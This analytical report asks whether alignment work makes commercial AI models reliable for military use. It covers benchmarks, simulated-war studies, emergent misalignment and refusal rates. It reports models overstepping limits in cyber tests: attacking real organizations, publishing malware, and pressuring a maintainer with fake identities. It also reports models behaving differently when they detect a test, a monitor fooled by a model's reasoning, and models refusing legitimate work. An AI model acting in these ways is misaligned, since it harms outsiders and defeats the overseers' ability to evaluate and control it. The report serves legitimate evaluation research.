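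A supplier's influence is therefore greatest before it signs a contract. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for using that influence. Under the proposal, Google would have required human control over each use of force and barred the military from using its AI to turn bulk data into files on people who were not already under investigation. A company asked to permit "all lawful use" would have demanded the legal memoranda behind the intended uses, and a neutral auditor would have checked compliance on weapons. Turner says that specialists in military and surveillance law praised the draft, and that Hassabis passed it to policy staff, who had not evaluated it by the time Google signed. The Pentagon might well have rejected these terms, as it rejected Anthropic's much shorter list.

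The reply that a careful supplier is better than a less careful one is sound for harm that a company can prevent by building a better model. If Claude misreads fewer reports than the model that would replace it, people are safer even if Anthropic doesn't monitor how it is used. The reply is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because preventing that requires knowledge and control that the supplier usually gives up when it delivers the model.

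### Safetywashing

Even a claim to have built a better model needs scrutiny, because a company may credit safety research with improvements that came from making the model larger. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title's term for this practice of misrepresenting gains in capability as advances in safety.

They tested how easily it could happen. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings matched exactly. They counted correlations below 40 percent as low. In the table, a negative figure means more capable models behaved worse.

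| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Avoiding ruthless behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could raise its scores in the first three rows just by training a bigger model. The buyer would still benefit, because a model with fewer misconceptions is more useful whatever the cause. But the buyer would be wrong to expect the same improvement in the last row, which matters to an analyst whose commander already believes an attack is coming.

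The models in the study are now old, but later reviews also find that more capable models are not always safer. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several benchmarks give early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict. A seller can therefore show that it did real safety work by reporting results that greater capability alone would not have produced.

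The charge of safetywashing best fits Anthropic's broad claim that its research makes Claude reliable enough for sensitive work. When DefenseScoop asked for evidence, the company cited public leaderboards on hallucination and resistance to manipulation. A good hallucination score may mostly reflect capability, as the misconception scores did. Resistance to manipulation is better evidence of safety work. Anthropic did not separate the effects of capability and safety work, so a critic can say only that its claim may be safetywashing. xAI's "truth-seeking" claim has a similar weakness, because a model can give more true answers by knowing more.

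The term does not fit most of the other claims. Google's promises were about secure hosting, and "responsible" was too vague to disguise anything. By excluding Claude from fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic admitted that the model was not capable enough for them. OpenAI's claims about classifiers and cleared staff concern control over the model, and a more capable model would not make them true. Those claims may still be exaggerated, but a buyer would have to test the controls to find out.

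## Does alignment work make models reliable enough for military use?

A company can answer a charge of safetywashing by showing that its alignment work reduces failures its customers care about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. This makes a well-aligned model reliable by definition, but a buyer cannot infer from it that alignment research produces such models. It is more useful to examine separately the failures that matter most to a military user, which are factual errors, answers that tell users what they want to hear, manipulation by hostile input, and the pursuit of a goal by forbidden means.

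### Errors of fact

Developers reduce factual errors by improving the training data, rewarding correct answers and letting the model look things up. Much of this is ordinary capability work. Alignment work contributes more to calibration, which means a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90 percent confidence to each of 100 summaries, about 90 of them will be accurate.

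*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks. They attempted each task five times and rated their own confidence afterward. Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. These results give Anthropic's sales argument some support.

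But good calibration isn't enough for an analyst to know which summaries to check. If a model reports 90 percent confidence in every summary and gets 90 percent of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help her find the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured whether models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Recent models had generally improved at this in customer service but not noticeably on the general tasks, where some of the newest did worse.

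### Telling users what they want to hear

Researchers call this failure sycophancy, and a standard alignment method can cause it. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Developers can counter this by training the model on questions where the user is wrong, and by testing whether it still answers correctly after a user states a false opinion. Ren and colleagues found that making models more capable does not fix sycophancy.

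Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured a related weakness. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. In half the trials, the prompt included one extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell in all 20 models.

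The extra sentence contained no facts about the war. A model that changes its judgment when it learns what the questioner is looking for might also change it when a commander makes clear that he expects an attack. An agency could test this by giving a model the same 200 reports twice, once with a note that the commander expects an attack and once with a note that he doubts it. If the two sets of warnings differ, the model is responding to the commander's view as well as to the reports.

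### Hostile input

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a document that a model will read. Developers train models on examples of these attacks so that they treat text in a document as information, not orders. Developers also run classifiers that screen what the model reads. The results in *Beyond the Leaderboard* suggest that the training helps.

An average success rate can mislead a buyer, because attackers choose their inputs and can keep trying. If each planted instruction has an independent 1 percent chance of working, an adversary who plants 100 has a 63 percent chance of at least one working.

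Harmless changes of wording can make models fail. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task in five ways that kept its meaning. Many models remained sensitive to the phrasing, although most handled broken tools and changed data formats well. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks, but this sensitivity is a promising weakness for an attacker to try to exploit.

### Forbidden means

A model may also pursue its assigned goal by means that its operators forbade, or would have forbidden if they had thought of them. For example, an officer might ask a model to find out why a delivery is late, and the model might use a password it came across to enter another unit's records. The model would be working toward the right goal and might even return the right answer.

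Developers work against this by rewarding models for stopping or asking when no permitted route exists, running tests that tempt them to break rules, and monitoring the reasoning they write before acting. In the customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke rules, such as the duty to verify a customer's identity, much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Serious violations were rare, but the researchers warned that even a few could rule out using a model where the stakes are high.

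### Why small error rates matter more in long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, and all of them have to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. The table gives the results for tasks of different lengths.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
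| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In document review, one error usually leaves the rest of the work usable. If a model summarizes 100 reports with 99 percent accuracy, it will misstate about one of them, and the other summaries will still be good. The analyst can check the summaries against their sources before anyone acts on them.

Now suppose the same model runs a supply operation alone. It reads the inventory, chooses a route, books the transport and redirects the trucks, 100 steps in all, and each step relies on the ones before it. With the same 99 percent accuracy at each step, it succeeds only 37 percent of the time. To succeed in 99 operations out of 100, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that a model that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant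 but unacceptable when it works unattended.

The formula assumes that steps are independent and that mistakes can't be repaired, but real tasks often violate both assumptions. A model that is 99 percent accurate per step but corrects nine in ten of its mistakes is in effect 99.9 percent accurate per step, and completes about 90 percent of 100-step tasks. Mistakes may also cluster in a few unusual tasks. More tasks then succeed than the formula predicts, but those that fail may contain many errors.

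The clustering is dangerous when an early wrong conclusion causes it. If a model misidentifies an approaching warship as a fishing boat at step 5, it may interpret every later radar reading to fit. Having a second copy of the model check the work may not help much, because it may have the same blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of mistakes, together they miss 1 percent when their misses are independent, but still 10 percent when they miss the same ones.

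Repeated trials can reveal failures that a single demonstration does not. A model that succeeds at a task 80 percent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding in all five. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all 15 models they tested, which often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

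In a study of 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the quality of the models' confidence ratings. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar overall results. This counts against Anthropic's claim that Claude is "uniquely suited" to sensitive work, although none of the tasks was military and a different set might have shown differences between the companies. Calibration and rule-keeping improved while consistency hardly changed, which suggests that developers improve what they train for.

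### Models in simulated wars

Most public research on models' military judgment uses simulations in which a model plays a leader or commander. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Rivera and colleagues reported in 2024 that five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate conflicts, and Xu and colleagues found a similar tendency in 12 newer models in 2025. Later studies have examined more specific decisions.

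*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as they acted for nations in 90 simulated multi-turn crises across three regions. All three targeted civilian objects, which violates the principle of distinction in the law of war, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice of model could affect how often it received unlawful suggestions.

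The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on. On Drinkall's scale of simulated civilian casualties, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that asked each model for only one decision would have missed this increase. Tests that score only military success could miss the civilian strikes too. According to *WARBENCH* (2026), evaluators of military language models have mainly measured tactical success.

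In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models did launch strategic nuclear attacks, but rarely. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the violence, but none of them, including Anthropic's Claude, ever made a concession or withdrew.

The largest of these studies comes from researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that helps build military planning systems. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure.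 Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The Chinese models ERNIE and GLM chose a nuclear option 8 percent and 23 percent of the time, respectively. Most of these choices were threats. Google's Gemini recommended not escalating in 58 percent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear force most often, in 1.9 percent. A buyer who looked only at how often Gemini recommended not escalating would have missed these rarer and much worse answers.

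Answers to the same question often varied, matching across all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Some variation was to be expected because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows variation, but neither is a reason to choose a different policy. The models almost never refused to answer, so their commercial safety training had evidently not trained them to decline nuclear decisions, at least in a multiple-choice exercise.

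### How far simulated choices predict real ones

These simulations are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what one would do in a war. The models chose from short menus, without the staff, intelligence or legal advice that a real commander has. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence such a decision by drafting the options. If it tends to suggest threats and seldom concessions, as the models in Payne's simulation might, even a careful commander could be choosing from a skewed list.

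Seemingly irrelevant details can also change the results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Their experiment could not show whether this was a sensible response to North Korea's position or a prejudice learned from the training text. Either way, the percentages describe a model's answers to particular questions and do not measure a general tendency to favor nuclear war.

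In Chupilkin's experiment, announcing an alignment test changed the reasons behind the models' choices as well as their willingness to fight. Without the announcement, the probability of success had the largest effect on the choices of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. A tester who announced the purpose of the test would therefore not have measured how the models decided otherwise.

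Chupilkin used one unusually blunt sentence and did not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But modern models can often detect that they are being tested without being told. A model may therefore behave well in a simulation partly because it has detected the test. Bad results can mislead too, since a model may behave more recklessly when it treats the scenario as a game. In 2026, several models under test reached real computer systems, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare behavior in simulations with behavior on real systems.

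### Real systems by mistake

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six.

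Three models were involved, with different outcomes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognized that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model compromised a third organization's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

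The Mythos 5 run shows how an early false belief can spoil a long task. The model first wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded, on poor evidence, that it was in a simulation. It interpreted later signs to fit that belief, and its later mistakes depended on it.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, after a closer study that also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic instead attributed the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before, stopping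 only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

AISI had encountered similar behavior in its own test in late July. To measure the models' full abilities, it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Its *Incident Report* described 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

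In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

The conditions explain part of what happened. Nobody had told the models not to deceive outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But the behavior also appeared in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed. A military cyber unit could easily recreate the other conditions, because it may want a model that attacks networks, works for hours on hard problems and has few filters. The incidents are therefore more relevant to such a unit than to an analyst who wants summaries.

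### Saying the right thing and doing another

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about its target. The researchers replayed the run in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, each time adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

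An agency that only questioned Mythos 5 about the rules would have received reassuring answers. A model could likewise answer an exam on the law of war correctly and then ignore that law deep into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they lacked the information about its training to confirm this. Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Military buyers therefore have a strong reason to test a model's behavior over a whole task as well as its answers to questions.

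### Are newer models better?

Järviniemi and colleagues next built 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
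| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. OpenAI's results worsened from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when the model held back, its written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. A more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone further.

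There is some direct evidence that alignment training helped Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in that training. This is close to the comparison needed to support the company's sales argument, because the researchers changed the amount of alignment training and observed the effect. But the company that sells the models ran the experiment, which covered only one kind of failure.

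The newer models may also be better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Anthropic's own replication produced worse results. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, always after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

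Opus 5 attempted the forbidden act in 1 percent of runs in one test and did something comparable in about 30 percent of runs in another. Both tests dealt with cyberattacks, but they used different scenarios and counted different things. Safety engineers require a failure rate for a defined use, and neither figure could serve as one. Both tests do suggest that Anthropic's later models behave better than Mythos 5, which is useful to an agency choosing between them.

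Other tests have found better behavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused legitimate work, which a commander would also count as a failure.

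The evidence is fairly encouraging for document review, where better calibration helps the reviewer and a person can catch many of the remaining mistakes before they do harm. The evidence on unattended action supports Amodei's statement that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He said this in February 2026, and developers have since released better models. But the incidents that summer involved models far more capable than those the military was using then, and one of those models came from his company's most advanced line.

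Safeguards outside the model can make up for some of its unreliability. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and that its new live monitors reliably caught such behavior. But a separate monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. On a classified network where the seller cannot watch its model, the military would have to do the monitoring itself.

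## Do published safety results hold for the classified versions?

The models in these tests were commercial or internal research versions. A buyer who draws comfort from the results for a model on a classified network relies on an inference:

1. The developer or an outside evaluator tested the commercial model and published the results.
2. The developer made the government version from that model.
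3. The results therefore describe the government version too.

The conclusion follows only if nothing important changed along the way. Four things might have.

| What may differ | Why a published result may not carry over |
|---|---|
| Further training | It alters the model itself, so any behavior may have shifted |
| Fewer refusals | Results on dangerous requests no longer apply, by design |
| Tools and data | Error rates on public web pages may not match those on secret reports |
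| Monitoring | A result for a model with classifiers does not describe one without them |

The last row of the table can be settled without an experiment. Anthropic found that its classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July 2026, but the monitor on Claude Gov can only record a score. The finding therefore offers no reassurance about the Pentagon's network, even if the model there is identical. It is harder to settle whether further training changes other behavior, a question researchers have studied closely since 2025.

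### What narrow training changes elsewhere

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's behavior on unrelated subjects. A developer who fine-tunes a model on intelligence documents expects it to improve at those and otherwise stay much the same. But in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user, and afterward the model sometimes praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 percent of answers to 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

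Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

Others have since reproduced it with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight freely downloadable models on 13 datasets of bad examples. They measured eight behaviors before and after, including deception and sycophancy, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the share of the remaining room for worsening that a model used up:

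(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 50 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 70 percent after would score 0.4. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and had no clear relation to model size. The two newest models scored lowest, which is encouraging, but the researchers suspected that the training method had barely reached much of Qwen's unusual architecture.

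The control models are more relevant to a government version. Domingues and colleagues trained them on the same questions with good answers instead of bad ones, and the models' scores stayed near zero. This effect is therefore probably a small risk for a developer who fine-tunes a model on accurate summaries of foreign naval reports.

It is harder to classify a correct explanation of how a nerve agent works, which is appropriate for a cleared analyst but not for users of a public chatbot. The closest parallel is the security-course experiment, which also gave dangerous material a legitimate purpose. A later study found the experiment's result less reassuring than it had seemed.

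### When the standard tests come back clean

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models that had seemed aligned, adding details from or similar to the training data to the questions. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the security-course examples, became significantly misaligned when the questions included such details, for example a statement that the task was educational.

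In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it eight ordinary questions 100 times each and got no misaligned answers. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of the time when told to format its answers as computer code. Even after further training on 10,000 good examples, a model could pass the usual tests but still misbehave when the cue was present.

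In routine use, a government model's inputs would be full of cues from its special training, such as classification markings, report formats and military abbreviations. An evaluator without access to classified work would test it with ordinary questions, which lack those cues and would therefore be the least likely to reveal any fault caused by the fine-tuning.

A single overall score can also hide a fault. Across Domingues and colleagues' eight models, training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight usual questions but worsened discrimination by an average of 0.18 on their scale. Training on one set of bad mathematics answers also produced a rate of zero but worsened deception by 0.31. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results on each behavior, especially deception, which worsened in every model.

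There are reasons not to make too much of this research. The experimenters deliberately trained models on bad data that a careful company would try to keep out. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. They also found that quick repairs largely stopped working once they controlled for the length of the answers.

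Remedies have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the model already had. Suppressing that pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. A similar intervention on the Llama model, made after its training on financial advice, cut them only from 40.7 percent to between 21 and 24 percent. Given Dubiński and colleagues' results, a buyer would want evidence that any reduction to zero also holds on questions that resemble the training data.

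This is a strong reason to test Claude Gov and other government versions again after their last round of training, on the sort of documents they will handle. It is not evidence that any of them is misaligned.

### Refusing as a defect

Developers still have a good reason to alter the model. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), they had US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, write 221 realistic questions that soldiers commonly need answered but that a commercial model might classify as unsafe. For instance, soldiers need to understand terrorists' methods to defend against them. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. The table shows some of the results, leaving out blank answers and the few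 cases in which a model lacked the knowledge to reply.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, tuned for military use | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |

The worst of the 34 models refused 98.2 percent of requests. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 refused equally often, although Anthropic, unlike xAI, advertised its caution. Given these figures, the Pentagon's wish for "minimal refusal rates" seems less like a demand for a model that disregards the law.

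The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so the percentages don't reflect everyday use. If five of an analyst's 200 questions were of this kind, GPT-5.2 would probably refuse all five and might answer the other 195, but those five could matter most. A deflection, in which the model gives a vague general answer or changes the subject, may do more damage than a refusal because the analyst might mistake it for a complete answer.

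Military training does not always loosen a model. EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tuned for military work, refused almost exactly as often as the original, which refused 97 percent of the time. In this case the commercial model's behavior carried over to the military version, although the customer would have preferred fewer refusals.

### Fewer refusals without loosening the rest

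Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned blank responses to 12.8 percent of the veterans' questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attributed to filters running alongside the model. A company can switch those filters off for a cleared customer without retraining the model, so published results about the model itself would still apply.

Refusals that come from the model's own training are harder to remove. FitzGerald and colleagues altered the finished EdgeRunner 20B to suppress them. Raising its answer rate from 3 to 69.5 percent lowered its score on other military tasks by an average of 2 percent, but lowered its score on a test of common misconceptions by 13 percent. Raising the answer rate to 93 percent lowered its score on the other military tasks by 14 percent. When the researchers compared the answers, they found no particular pattern in the failures, only that the heavily altered models reasoned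 wrongly more often.

That could leave an analyst worse off, because she can see a refusal but may not notice the error that replaces it. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that developers should build military models without training them to refuse military questions in the first place. Their company would benefit if the Pentagon agreed, but the finding has some credibility because their own product failed to answer. They also wanted to keep many other safety behaviors and remove only those that interfere with a mission.

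It seems likely that a developer can do this, since training on good answers did little harm in the controls, but someone would have to check, and the refusal rate alone is a bad guide. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 3 12B refused slightly more often after training on bad answers, by 2.5 percentage points on average, while its deception score worsened by 0.587. A tester who measured only refusals might have concluded that the model had become more cautious.

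FitzGerald and colleagues measured their altered models' knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions. They did not test whether the models would flatter a commander or break rules in the middle of a long task, areas where the commercial models' record is weakest.

### What sellers publish and what they can see

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what risks they found. A card for the parent model can't show whether those findings hold for its government version. Neither Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov nor OpenAI's account of its Pentagon agreement included test results for the models supplied.

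Outside evaluators cannot easily supply the missing results, because Anthropic limits access to Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic could still compare Claude Gov with its parent model without revealing secrets. It could ask both models the same unclassified questions and publish how much each behavior changed, as Domingues and colleagues did.

Such a comparison would cover the model only up to delivery. A company can often learn from what happens to a commercial product afterward. Anthropic discovered its July incidents by reviewing its own test runs, but it cannot review the Pentagon's records or see which documents and tools officials have connected to Claude. OpenAI may see more through its classifiers and cleared staff, at least outside the most sensitive work. A failure that appears only in secret reports could therefore continue for months without the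 knowledge of the people best able to fix it.

### How many clean trials are enough

A government model that makes no serious mistakes in 100 test tasks could still make one in every 50 tasks on average. A model with that error rate has a 13 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without a serious mistake.

If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

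(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Under this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

A tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent. The table applies the rule to engineers' Safety Integrity Levels, assuming an expert takes ten minutes to judge each answer.

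| Level | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 | 5 hours |
| 2 | 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

Level 4 would occupy one expert for about two and a half years, longer than most frontier models stay current. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim from 3,000 to about 4,700. If a model answered all 221 of the veterans' questions, that would show only that it refuses fewer than about 1.4 percent of such questions.

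Anthropic's July incidents illustrate how rare a serious failure can be. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have a 12 percent chance of including one. The incidents required a configuration mistake, so one in 23,500 is not the models' own failure rate.

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to the ordinary questions, so the rule puts its rate of misaligned answers below 0.4 percent. That was correct for those questions, but the rate on the fishing trip question was more than 20 times that limit. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 50 scenarios would also reveal little, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle most of the others too.

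This is why the inference that safety results carry over from the commercial model to the government version is worth money to a seller. If the inference holds, every trial of the commercial model counts toward the government version's total, which would otherwise start from zero.

### Who could do the testing

The Pentagon's own testers, who already try out each new Claude model, are in the best position to check whether published safety results hold for the classified versions. They have the government version, real documents and users who can say what a serious mistake would be. But the public cannot see their scores or how many trials they ran. The testing clause in OpenAI's contract covers AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so it would not cover an analyst's use of a model to write summaries.

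The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, is further from the buyer, but federal review of new models is voluntary. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump set up a process for reviewing certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether a government version of an already reviewed model needs its own review.

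The center's independence is also in doubt. By November it appeared to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. An administration that wants AI in military service quickly might not welcome a finding that a model needs another 500 hours of tests.

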